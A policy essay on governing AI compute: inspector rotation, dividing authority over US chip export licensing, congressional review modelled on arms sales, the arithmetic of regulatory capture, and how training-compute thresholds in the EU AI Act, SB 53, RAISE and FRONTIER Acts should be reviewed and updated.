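A government inspectorate for data centres could adopt most of these practices. It should post inspectors in pairs for four or five years, replace them one at a time and then move them to another company's sites. Each year, an outsider should repeat a few inspections at randomly chosen sites. The inspectorate should let inspectors stay for their whole careers, since forcing them out would push them towards jobs at the companies they had just inspected.

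An international inspectorate may have to limit how long its inspectors serve, as the OPCW does, because governments want jobs for their own nationals. Many inspectors would then return to government jobs at home, and an inspector who expects to work for a government has a reason not to accuse it of hiding chips. The inspectorate could reduce this risk by never sending inspectors to their own countries and by offering long contracts to the few specialists it cannot easily replace.

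Rotation has less to offer in chip licensing. Random assignment would stop an exporter from steering its applications to a friendly official, but Nvidia and AMD make so many of the important applications that every official would soon know their lawyers. Investigators should stay with a case until it ends. The inquiry into Megaspeed has run since 2024, and if the team had changed every two years, each new one would have had to learn a complicated network of companies from scratch. Rotating junior staff would not have changed the H200 decision either, because the White House made it.

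## Dividing authority between several bodies

Rotation changes which officials handle a case, but someone above them can still decide it alone. Governments divide authority to prevent this. They can have one agency promote an industry and another regulate it, require several agencies to agree on a decision, or let one body review and reverse another's decisions. American chip licensing relies mainly on agreement between departments, and Congress may soon add its own review.

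### Separating promotion from regulation

A 1954 law required the US Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage companies to build nuclear power plants and to keep the plants safe. At hearings in 1972 and 1973, some of the commission's experts doubted that emergency cooling systems would work as well as its leaders claimed. Congress abolished the commission in 1974. Its regulatory work went to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and its research and development work went to an agency that later joined the Department of Energy.

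The new regulator was sometimes tougher. In March 1979 it ordered five reactors to shut down because of an error in their earthquake calculations. Two weeks later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission found that the old promotional outlook still influenced the NRC, whose staff had largely come from the old agency. The NRC then tightened its rules considerably, but the accident explains this better than the reorganisation does.

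Separation did not end leniency either. In late 2001 the NRC let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio postpone a safety inspection by several weeks. Workers then found that acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had agreed to the delay largely to save the owner money. Some critics instead think the NRC became too cautious, because it approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012. However, utilities had begun cancelling orders before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

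The Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, had an even sharper conflict of interest. It leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them and policed the safety of their rigs. One inspector examined a company's platforms while negotiating a job with it. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in 2010, the department split the service into separate offices for revenue, leasing and safety.

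The department also hired more inspectors and barred them from inspecting a former employer for two years, so it is hard to tell how much the split itself achieved. Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office, reported in 2016 that the safety bureau was still investigating accidents under policies from before the disaster. The leasing and safety bureaus both answered to the same interior secretary. In 2019, under a new administration, the safety bureau relaxed well-control rules it had written three years earlier.

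The Commerce Department has a similar conflict over chips. Its Bureau of Industry and Security licenses exports, but the bureau's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2025 also lists among its achievements the negotiation of AI partnerships under which Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates can invest in American chips. Commerce also holds the stake of about 10 percent that the government took in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. An official who has negotiated a sale is badly placed to judge whether it is safe. Moving the negotiations to another part of Commerce would help a little, but the Interior Department's experience suggests that a secretary who wants sales can still press both offices.

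### How four departments review a licence

The Departments of Defense, State and Energy can examine any export licence application that Commerce receives. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Procedures for processing license applications* sets a deadline for each step, and the deadlines total 90 days.

| Step | Who decides or acts | Days allowed | Latest day |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check | The bureau approves, returns or refers the application, or says it intends to refuse it | 9 | 9 |
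| Recommendations | Defense, State and Energy each recommend approval, with or without conditions, or refusal | 30 | 39 |
| Operating Committee | If the agencies disagree, the committee's chair decides | 14 | 53 |
| Appeal | Any agency that disagrees | 5 | 58 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote | 11 | 69 |
| Appeal | The head of a dissenting agency | 5 | 74 |
| Export Administration Review Board | Majority vote | 11 | 85 |
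| Appeal to the president | The head of a dissenting agency | 5 | 90 |

If Defense objects to a sale that the other three departments support, it can appeal all the way to the president, but it cannot stop the sale at any stage. It must also give legal reasons within 30 days, because silence counts as no objection. A Senate-confirmed official, or someone acting in such a post, must sign any appeal from the Operating Committee, so a career expert's objection goes no further than that committee unless a political appointee takes it up.

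Commerce has more influence than its single vote gives it, because it chairs every level below the president. The Operating Committee's chair can approve a licence even if all the other departments object, though they can then appeal. Commerce also controls most of the information. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) found that reports on the reliability of foreign buyers were on a classified website that few Defense and Energy staff could open. Officials said they had sometimes recommended refusing an application just to start a dispute, because Commerce then had to share what it knew.

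While looking up precedents, Defense officials also happened to find seven licences from which Commerce had removed conditions that the Operating Committee had agreed. Commerce told GAO that it had removed conditions from five because they were redundant or irrelevant, and had ultimately imposed conditions on the other two. Even if that is right, agreement between departments is a weak safeguard when one of them can change the agreed conditions afterwards without telling the others.

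The 90-day limit is weaker than it looks. The clock stops while officials wait for the applicant, check the buyer or consult a foreign government. If the 90 days run out anyway, the licence is neither granted nor refused by default, so the application stays pending and the exporter cannot ship the goods.

### Delay and its critics

In the 2023 fiscal year the bureau processed 37,943 applications in an average of 38 days and refused 2 percent of them, according to Marine Link. It approved 85 percent, as Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports, and returned most of the rest without a decision. In 2025 it processed about 30,500 in an average of 62 days.

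A July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) attributes the slowdown to the bureau's current leadership and the Commerce Department's loss of roughly a fifth of its staff. But the bureau's figures show that the average had already reached 60 days in 2024, under Biden. Part of the cause is probably older. GAO found that applications rose by 53 percent between 2013 and 2023, while the licensing office grew from 217 funded positions to 218 by 2024.

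Exporters describe much longer waits. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, surveyed 31 of them in early 2026 for its paper *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*. More than half reported average reviews of over 180 days, and a third reported more than 300. The sample was small, and trade associations that want faster licensing distributed the survey. The official average is also flawed, because it leaves out applications that the bureau has not finished processing, however long it has held them.

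These delays do not show that four departments are too many, since the same departments followed the same steps in 2023, when the average was 38 days. Several exporters told CSIS that applications for China seemed to be stuck at the final stage, waiting for the bureau's own leaders to settle a policy. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China industry survey* (2026) also suggests a problem within the bureau. Only 30 percent of the companies surveyed thought that the bureau largely followed its own procedures and timelines, compared with 47 percent for the other export control agencies.

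A slow and secretive process also makes a regulator easier to capture. Some firms told CSIS that they had hired lawyers with personal connections to bureau officials just to learn the status of an application. Smaller companies are less able to buy that kind of access.

Critics who worry about security complain that the process approves too many licences. In its annual report, the bureau accuses the Biden administration of "rubber-stamping" more than 2,100 licences for companies on the department's trade blacklist, mostly for the Chinese companies SMIC and Huawei. In November 2026 Brian Mast made a similar charge against the Trump administration by releasing its chip licensing records. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), the records include requests by Nvidia to sell through possible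 smuggling fronts, and the approvals for Tencent and Alibaba. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) notes that the Pentagon added some of the approved buyers to its list of alleged Chinese military companies only after Commerce had cleared their licences.

The other departments may have had some effect on the H200 licences. The Standard's *Nvidia AI chip sales to China stalled by US security review* carries a Financial Times report, which Reuters could not immediately verify, that the State Department held out for tougher terms after Commerce had finished its analysis. However, the president had already decided to allow the sales. The departments could argue about conditions, but every appeal ultimately went to him.

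Newer chip rules require even less agreement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extends licensing for advanced chips to five countries with a high risk of smuggling, including Malaysia and Singapore. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser, but doesn't need the consent of either.

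### Fifty years of reviewing arms sales

Congress reviews large arms sales under a law from 1976. The president must notify Congress 30 days before completing a sale above a set value, such as $14 million for major equipment. The notice period for close allies is 15 days. Congress can block the sale by passing a resolution of disapproval. The Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet* (2024) counts 298 such resolutions since 1974, when an earlier version of the procedure began. None permanently stopped a sale, though one became law in 1985 and delayed an arms sale to Jordan.

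The president's veto is the usual explanation for why Congress struggles to block arms sales. The Stimson Center's *Eroding What's Left of Congressional Arms Transfer Oversight* notes that the president will almost certainly veto a resolution against a sale, and that overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. In 2019 Congress passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. President Trump vetoed them, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

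But the veto does not explain the whole record. Until 1986 simple majorities in both chambers could block a sale without the president's signature, and no resolution succeeded then either. The closest attempt came in 1981, when the House voted 301 to 111 against selling radar aircraft to Saudi Arabia but the Senate backed President Reagan 52 to 48. Many legislators evidently do not want to defeat a president in public over a foreign sale. In April 2026 only 36 senators voted to advance a resolution against a sale to Israel, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*.

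Private pressure has worked better. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026) describes an informal practice that began with a Defense Department letter in February 1976. The government now tells the foreign affairs committees about a planned sale 20 to 40 days before the formal notice. If a senior member places a "hold" on the sale, the State Department usually waits and negotiates. Strong opposition at this stage has changed the timing and content of some sales and may have stopped others before formal notice. These effects are hard to measure because there is little public record of sales that officials abandon at this stage.

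A hold has no legal force. Khawam recounts that in February 2025 the administration ignored one and went ahead with $8 billion in arms sales to Israel. Presidents can also skip the 30 days by declaring an emergency, as the current administration did in March 2026 for sales to Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan.

Holds also give a few people a lot of power. Robert Menendez, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, blocked the sale of F-16 fighter jets to Turkey for years. In 2024 a jury convicted him of taking bribes, partly in return for using his position to help Egypt obtain American military aid. If one person can delay a sale, a buyer or a rival seller needs to win over only that person.

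### What this record predicts for chip licences

If Congress gains a similar power over chips, as the AI OVERWATCH Act proposes, it will probably almost never block a licence by a vote. The effect will come from the notice, which tells legislators who is buying and gives them time to object. Mast's release of the licensing records, under a power the 2018 export control law already gave him, shows how useful such information can be. The records were far more detailed than anything Commerce had published.

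Holds will probably matter less for chips than for weapons. The State Department tolerates them partly because a public fight in Congress would embarrass a friendly government waiting for its order. An administration that approves chip sales to Chinese companies has less reason to worry about embarrassing the buyer, and the current administration opposes the policy behind the review.

Congress would also have less time to stop a chip sale than an arms sale. It can pass a law to block an arms sale at any point before delivery, and a fighter jet often takes years to build. An exporter with chips in a warehouse could ship them within days of receiving a licence, so opponents would have to stop the sale during the notice period, which is about as long as a congressional recess.

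Congress could make its review much stronger by requiring a vote of approval for each sale of a listed chip. A president who wanted a sale would then need a majority in both chambers, whereas under the arms-sales rule opponents need two-thirds of both to block one. But Congress would have to vote on every sale, including sensible ones, and its record on renewing expired laws suggests that many would be delayed. The rule would therefore suit a few very large sales to rivals better than routine licensing.

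### The arithmetic of capture

Simple probability shows what dividing authority can achieve. Suppose five bodies share control of a chip regulator, and an industry has a 20 percent chance of capturing each one, independently of the others. If the decision belonged to one body alone, the chance of a captured decision would be 0.2. If the five decide by majority vote, the industry needs at least three of them:

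P(3 or more) = 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

A majority rule therefore cuts the risk from 20 percent to about 6 percent. Now suppose that all five must agree before anything changes. The industry needs only one ally to block a reform it dislikes:

P(at least 1) = 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

The same unanimity rule protects well against a bad change, because the industry would have to capture all five bodies to push one through, and the chance of that is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. So unanimity is a good rule unless the existing policy needs repair. The same calculation applies to a chip that needs cryptographic keys from several parties to run.

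The weak point of dividing authority is the assumption that the bodies are independent. The president appoints and can dismiss the leaders of all four departments that review chip licences. The departments also hear from the same companies and depend on files that Commerce controls, so pressure that sways one department is likely to reach the others.

Now suppose the model includes a 10 percent chance of a shared pressure, such as a president who wants sales, that captures all five bodies at once. Each body's total risk stays at 20 percent if it has an 11 percent chance of being captured separately when there is no shared pressure. The chance that the industry holds a majority then almost doubles, from 6 percent to 11 percent, while the chance that it holds at least one body falls from 67 percent to 50 percent. If the five were only ever captured together, both figures would be 20 percent,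 and dividing authority would achieve nothing.

Adding more bodies helps less than choosing bodies that answer to different people. A fifth executive department would add little to the present system. Congress would be a more useful addition because the president does not appoint its members, although chipmakers can lobby them too.

### Veto players and stale rules

The political scientist George Tsebelis explained in *Veto Players* (2002) why systems with many checks tend to keep their existing policies. Each veto player accepts a change only if it brings the rules closer to the policy it prefers. Adding a veto player can make change harder but never easier. The distance between the players' preferences matters more than their number.

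Suppose a chip performance threshold is set at 8, on an invented scale, and officials can change it only if every department agrees. Commerce wants it at 10 and State wants it at 6, so State would block any increase and Commerce any decrease. As ordinary chips improve, both departments raise their preferred threshold by 1 a year. State's preference passes 8 after two years, and from then on both want a higher threshold.

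If Defense gains a veto and initially prefers a threshold of 4, the deadlock lasts four years instead of two, because Defense's preference takes that long to reach 8. By then State would like 10 and Commerce 14, so both would consider the threshold well out of date. If Energy also gains a veto but prefers 5, nothing changes, because its preference lies between those of Defense and Commerce. The threshold ossifies even though no department has been captured and each is following its honest view.

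The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate their controls on dual-use exports, updates its lists by consensus, so any member can block a change. Western officials have blamed Russia, which is a member, for blocking new controls since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. In 2024 the United States and several allies began to adopt matching controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment outside the arrangement. Countries also formed a smaller group without Russia after it closed UN monitoring teams.

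American export licensing has mostly avoided deadlock because its rules give no department a true veto. Majority votes and a final appeal to the president mean that someone can always decide. The procedure still follows Clinton's 1995 order, although the 2018 law called for a review of how departments refer and escalate applications, as Fergusson and colleagues note.

### Where to divide authority over chips and data centres

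Different decisions in compute oversight need different rules. A licence to sell the strongest chips to a rival country should require written agreement from Commerce, Defense and State. Silence from any of them should count as refusal, because a wrong refusal is easier to undo than a wrong approval. The president can dismiss any secretary who refuses, so the departments should send their recommendations to the relevant congressional committees. The president could still force a sale through, but legislators would know which experts had objected.

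A majority of the departments should be able to raise or lower chip thresholds without unanimity, because the thresholds have to keep up with the technology. Any one department should also be able to tighten a threshold for 90 days when it finds a gap. The change would then end unless a majority confirmed it. The time limit matters because some companies gain from tighter rules, and with five bodies, such a company is likely to have captured at least one.

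Commerce should have to tell the other departments before it changes a condition they have agreed to, as GAO recommended and Commerce accepted. A bill announced in the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog* would write into law a 90-day deadline for licensing decisions and order an audit of the whole process. The audit is the more valuable part, since the bureau already has a 90-day deadline. A stricter deadline might also encourage officials to approve difficult applications without examining them properly, unless the bureau gets more licensing staff.

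For data centres, having different agencies handle promotion and regulation matters more than adding vetoes. The Department of Energy has much of the technical knowledge that inspectors would need, but it has also offered federal land to companies that want to build AI data centres. It could lend its experts to an inspectorate without running it. One agency should be able to order an inspection by itself, because a mistaken inspection disrupts a site for only a few days. Shutting down a site is much more serious, so it should require the agreement of a second agency, preferably one that has no part in building data centres.

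## Review triggers and compute thresholds that need updating

Even a threshold that officials can change by a simple vote goes out of date if nobody has to review it. A review trigger is a date, a measurement or an event that requires a body to reconsider a rule. It is milder than an expiry date because the rule usually stays in force during the review.

### What sets off a review

A calendar trigger requires a review at fixed times, such as every two years. Companies cannot manipulate the schedule, but the technology may change a month after a review ends.

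A measurement trigger starts a review when a number passes a set level, for example when ten companies have trained models above a compute threshold. This ties reviews more closely to actual developments, but whoever supplies the number can influence the timing.

An incident trigger starts a review only after something has gone wrong. If a model trained with less compute than the threshold broke into other companies' computers, that would be strong evidence that the threshold was too high, but the review would come too late to protect those companies.

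A petition trigger lets outsiders demand a review. Under the EU's AI Act, if the European Commission designates a model as a systemic risk, its developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. Companies can afford lawyers to write petitions, so petition triggers are likely to produce more requests for looser rules than for tighter ones.

How well all of these triggers work depends on what happens if the responsible body misses the review. The old rule can stay in force, end or change automatically. If it stays in force, officials who are content with the rule lose nothing by reviewing it late.

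### How often compulsory reviews happen

British law generally requires departments to review a regulation with significant effects within five years. The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC, 2025), an independent body that checks the evidence behind British regulations, describes further reviews every five years after that. In *Defra improves performance on post implementation reviews but other departments lag* (2025), the RPC reports that fewer than 40 percent of regulations have a review by the legal deadline.

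The environment department, Defra, once had a worse record. It had missed or been late with all 49 reviews that were due, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Regulator criticises Government departments for failing to hold post-implementation reviews*. Another seven were required but not yet due.

Publicity reduced the number of overdue reviews for a while. In 2025 RPC began to publish how far behind each department was and wrote to those furthest behind. Between April and December the number of overdue reviews fell from over 80 to 47, and Defra cut its own backlog from ten to one. RPC's *Progress stalls on post-implementation reviews* (2026) reports that the total was still 47 in May 2026, because new reviews had become overdue as departments cleared old ones. The energy department had missed two deadlines it had set itself. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which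 is responsible for AI policy, had also missed its deadline and had four reviews outstanding.

SMF, a British think tank, points out that departments suffer no consequence for ignoring the duty, and that ministers have political reasons to avoid reviews that might expose past mistakes. A completed review doesn't guarantee a better rule either. RPC complains in *From review to reform* (2026) that reviews too often find a regulation working badly "and yet nothing changes".

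Australia does better, completing nearly 100 percent of its required post-implementation reviews on time. SMF attributes this to the prime minister making the reviews a priority and to the government publicly naming late departments. Britain has also named late departments, with less success, so the prime minister's backing probably matters more.

Australia also uses a much stronger trigger. Under a 2003 law, most federal regulations expire about ten years after registration. To keep a regulation, a department has to remake it, unless the attorney-general postpones the expiry date or parliament votes to continue the rule. Somebody therefore has to act to keep a regulation in force, which the British duty does not require. But the law does not ensure a careful review, because a department can remake a rule almost word for word and can usually avoid a full impact analysis if it judges that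 the rule is working well.

### American limits on computer exports, 1992 to 2006

The United States has tried before to keep a compute threshold current. In the 1990s its export rules restricted powerful computers, whose performance officials measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces how the limit rose. The levels below from 1996 onward applied to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia.

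| Year | Level above which a sale needed a licence (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| 2000 | 12,300, then 20,000, then 28,000 |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, roughly doubling every year. Raising it was right, because by 2004 new desktop computers reached between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, and the 1996 limit would have required a licence to send many ordinary office machines to China.

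Congress worried that the limits were rising without enough thought about military uses. In 1997 it required exporters to give notice before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to about 50 countries, including China and Russia. If the Commerce, Defense, Energy or State Department objected within ten days, the sale needed a licence. The president could raise the notice level only after sending Congress a report and waiting six months, a period Congress cut to 60 days in October 2000. The statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604*, required each report to cover whether other countries sold comparable computers, all the potential military uses, and the effect of those uses on national security.

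GAO, Congress's audit office, repeatedly found these reports inadequate. The Clinton administration had defended its 1999 increase by calling the computers "widely available" and "uncontrollable", but GAO found no definition of either term in law or regulation. The two reports from 2000 discussed only some military uses and did not explain how those uses would affect national security. The increases took effect anyway, because the law required the president to send a report but set no consequence for an inadequate one.

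GAO also thought the government was measuring the wrong thing. Buyers could link many small computers into a cluster, and by 1999 people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from parts that were not export-controlled, while the licence limit in late 2000 was only 28,000. A Stanford study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense Departments had already judged MTOPS a poor benchmark in 1995. Clinton eventually agreed and wanted to end the controls in January 2001, but the 1997 law obliged him to keep them. In 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing it.

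In February 2006 President Bush replaced MTOPS with a measure called adjusted peak performance. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops (a teraflop is a trillion operations per second). Officials had sometimes raised the MTOPS limit every few months, but replacing the measure itself took more than ten years after the Stanford study.

The reasons for the new limit were no clearer than before. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reports that officials could not document why they had chosen 0.75 over the other levels they considered. Of the 29 computers Commerce had licensed with extensive conditions since 2002, 28 could now be exported to countries such as China without a licence. The Defense Department replied that the technology changed too fast for anyone to list every military use. That was a reasonable complaint about the law, but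 the administration had not asked Congress to change it.

The computer industry lobbied for higher limits and got them, but the old limits had become absurdly low, so regulatory capture alone does not explain the increases. The reports were supposed to show whether each increase was larger than the technology justified, but they never did.

Today's performance limits on AI chips have the same weakness that GAO described in MTOPS in 2000, because without a cap on quantity a buyer can link thousands of permitted chips. The January 2026 rule partly deals with this by capping the total number of H200 and MI325X chips that companies may ship to China.

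### Who can change the thresholds for AI models

The newer thresholds apply to the computing used to train a model, and legislators have made very different choices about who may change them.

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The AI Act requires the Commission to raise or lower this threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. The European Parliament or the member states' governments can block a change within three months, or six if they ask for more time. The Act sets no separate date for reviewing the threshold, although the Commission must review the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities are comparable to those of models above it, which reduces the harm from an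 outdated threshold.

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to these definitions every year, but only the legislature can act on the advice. The first report is due by 1 January 2027, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists no end date for the reporting duty.

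California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have had a state agency update the definition by regulation every year, according to LegiPlex. An early version of SB 53 gave the attorney general a similar power. Legislators replaced that power with the annual report, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. This choice may soon matter more, because California is also working on mandatory standards, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

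New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also uses thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million. The numbers are in the statute, so changing them would normally take another law.

The FRONTIER Act also starts from 10^26 operations, but officials could only raise its thresholds, not lower them. Section 3(f), in the version that the U.S. House of Representatives received in July 2026, lets the new under secretary for AI security "by regulation increase" the amounts of computing, revenue and spending that bring a developer under the law. At least every two years, the under secretary must decide whether an increase is warranted and publish the reasons.

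| Rule | Who can change the compute threshold | Direction | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Up or down | Whole Act by 2029, then every four years |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | State legislature | Up or down | Yearly report in California |
| FRONTIER Act | Under secretary, or Congress by a new law | Under secretary can only raise it | At least every two years |

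The bill lets the under secretary raise the threshold but not lower it, which does not fit the bill's own criteria. The criteria require a threshold that covers the models that present catastrophic risk, "taking into account advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Better algorithms let a developer build an equally dangerous model with fewer operations, so an under secretary who followed the criteria could have reason to lower the threshold but no power to do so.

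Raising the threshold would also be hard to undo. If one under secretary raised it to 10^27, the next could not bring it back to 10^26 without a new law. States could not fill the gap with their own laws, because the bill overrides state laws on the same subject.

The sponsors may have feared that a fixed number would gradually sweep in small companies. The law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) similarly suggests that more models could cross California's threshold as computing improves. Ordinary computers caught up with the MTOPS limit in the same way. Cheaper computing brings more developers above 10^26, but better algorithms let dangerous models stay below it, and a power to raise the threshold but not lower it can address only the first problem.

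### Sixfold gains in efficiency

Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that rate continues, a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take, after *t* years,

10^26 / 6^*t* operations

Training an equally capable model would take about 1.7 × 10^25 operations after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. It would fall below the American thresholds at once, and below the EU's after about 15 months.

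By the same arithmetic, if legislators want to keep covering the same level of capability, a threshold that was right at its last review is six times too high after one year, 36 times after two and nearly 1,300 times after four. Even if California's legislature acted immediately on each yearly report, the threshold would be six times too high by the time the next one arrived.

There is already evidence that a threshold of 10^26 operations is too high. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, states that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer than that, including some that advanced the frontier. It adds that public estimates of their training compute have usually been too high. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) calls this bad news for international agreements that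 rely on monitoring compute. A commenter points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's best models to have used more.

If so, Anthropic would still count as a frontier developer under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, because training one model above the threshold is enough. But many of the duties apply only to models that exceed it. A company could also spend billions of dollars training only efficient models below 10^26 operations and stay outside both regimes.

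The size of the problem depends on what a threshold is for. The FRONTIER Act targets dangerous abilities, so its threshold should fall as those abilities take less compute to produce, unless defences also improve. California's law aims partly to cover the leading companies. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* quotes a statement that the definition of a frontier developer should cover companies that are themselves "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". A threshold for the leading companies might have to rise if they start using much larger training runs. On Kaplan's figures, though, 10^26 misses some models that did advance the frontier, so it suits that purpose poorly too.

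On 30 November David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, criticised a proposed threshold of 10^25 operations, about a hundredth of the 10^27 associated with leading models. He said it could burden small developers and so help the richest laboratories (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026)). Kaplan's figures, published four days later, suggest that the gap between the proposed threshold and most Claude models is much smaller. The worry about small companies is legitimate, but a revenue or spending test protects them better than a high compute threshold. SB 53 already reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

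Spending may also be a more stable basis for a threshold than the size of one training run. Kaplan still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since companies need it for experiments as well as for the final run. The FRONTIER Act has a spending test for large developers, set at $1 billion over three years, but it applies only to those that have already trained a model above 10^26. Congress could instead apply the law to any developer that meets either test.

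### Formulas, officials and committees

A formula can change a threshold without anyone having to decide, as in American merger law. Companies must notify the government of mergers above a certain value, which the law adjusts each year in line with national income. The value began at $50 million and had reached $126.4 million by 2025. No company has to lobby for the change, and government statisticians who have no stake in mergers produce the income figures.

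Nobody publishes an equally reliable figure for algorithmic efficiency, but even a rough formula could be more accurate than a fixed threshold. Suppose a law divides the threshold by six every year. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the threshold will be four times too low after two years, while a fixed one would be nine times too high. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the threshold will be nearly three times too high after two years, while a fixed one would be 100 times too high.

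After five years, the formula would lower the threshold to about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, roughly a year's work for a single Nvidia H100 chip. The threshold would then cover hobbyists and no longer separate dangerous work from harmless work. A formula therefore needs a floor, below which legislators have to find another measure.

Industry can capture a formula when legislators write it, by pressing for a slow rate or a high floor. It can also influence the data the formula uses, because developers know how much compute their models used and outsiders mostly guess. A formula based on the companies' own figures would give each company a reason to report whatever moved the threshold in its favour.

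Delegating the decision to officials allows more judgement, but it gives lobbyists one office to concentrate on. Under the FRONTIER Act, lobbyists would have a reason to visit the under secretary only if they wanted a higher threshold. A power to move the threshold in either direction would at least bring in companies and campaigners who wanted a lower one, though some of the companies would mainly want to burden smaller rivals. The officials should have to publish the evidence each group gave them, which would have answered some of GAO's questions about the 0.75 limit.

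Expert committees know more than most officials, but many of the experts work for the companies the rules affect. The committee that advised Commerce on computer exports included representatives of firms that made controlled products. It examined three replacements for MTOPS, none of which solved the clustering problem. Industry representatives also sat on the working group that assessed computer performance before the 2006 change. Commerce probably could not have designed a workable measure without them, but they stood to gain from a generous limit.

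A ban on current industry employees would not solve this. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out SB 53, Singer and colleagues (2026) warn that acting too early could entrench ineffective policies, while waiting could leave the public exposed. The careers of the people who worked on the report also show how small the pool of experts is. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, another has joined California's emergency services office, and one of its advisers now works at OpenAI. This doesn't suggest that their advice was biased, but a committee that sets thresholds would draw on the same people. It should publish its members' interests and votes, and bar them from joining a regulated developer for a year after they leave the committee.

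In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects improvements in algorithms. But Kaplan thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It does not measure the effect of the reinforcement learning that follows, so a model could become much more dangerous without any change in its loss. A regulator would also have to accept each company's figure unless it had its own test text and access to the unfinished model.

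For now, a count of operations is easier to check than a model's loss. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to prefer definitions that outsiders can verify and that let developers know before training whether the law will cover them. Loss is poorly suited to the second requirement because developers can only predict it before training. It is probably best to keep a compute threshold as the first filter and copy the EU's power to designate a dangerous model that falls below it.

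### When a review is late

If a review of a training threshold is late, the threshold should automatically become stricter. Congress could, for example, give the under secretary a yearly deadline to review the FRONTIER Act's threshold and the power to raise or lower it. If the under secretary published no decision by the deadline, the threshold would fall to a sixth of its previous level, or about 1.7 × 10^25 operations the first time. Developers that wanted a higher threshold would then have a reason to press for a review on time. The snapback in the Iran nuclear deal worked in a similar way, because a deadlock restored the sanctions.

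This default would sometimes catch harmless models. The burden would be modest if the only consequences were a report and a closer look, and if small companies stayed exempt from the heavier duties. But the default would be too blunt for a rule that banned training above the threshold, because an administrative delay could suddenly make a lawful project illegal.

Chip exports need a different default, because loosening the rule is more dangerous than tightening it. If officials miss a review, the old performance limit should stay in force until they finish it, even if the limit has started to cover ordinary chips. For the same reason, the AI OVERWATCH Act's 24-month lock should block only increases in the limit. The lock would still protect against lobbying by chipmakers but let Commerce lower the limit in response to another chip like the H20.

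Congress should also avoid the weakness of the 1997 law, under which an incomplete report counted as much as a good one. It probably could not give GAO a veto over new thresholds, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that the head of GAO, whom Congress can remove, may not exercise executive power. It could instead delay each increase until GAO has published an assessment or 60 days have passed. Between 1999 and 2006, GAO usually reported after the president had announced the new limit, and in August 2000 the new licence limit took effect on the day it was announced.

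## Expiry and shared control built into chips

A chip with an expiry date in its firmware, the software that controls the hardware, will stop working or run without restrictions from the programmed day, regardless of any debate in Congress. By contrast, if a regulator misses a statutory deadline, officials and courts can still argue about what happens next.

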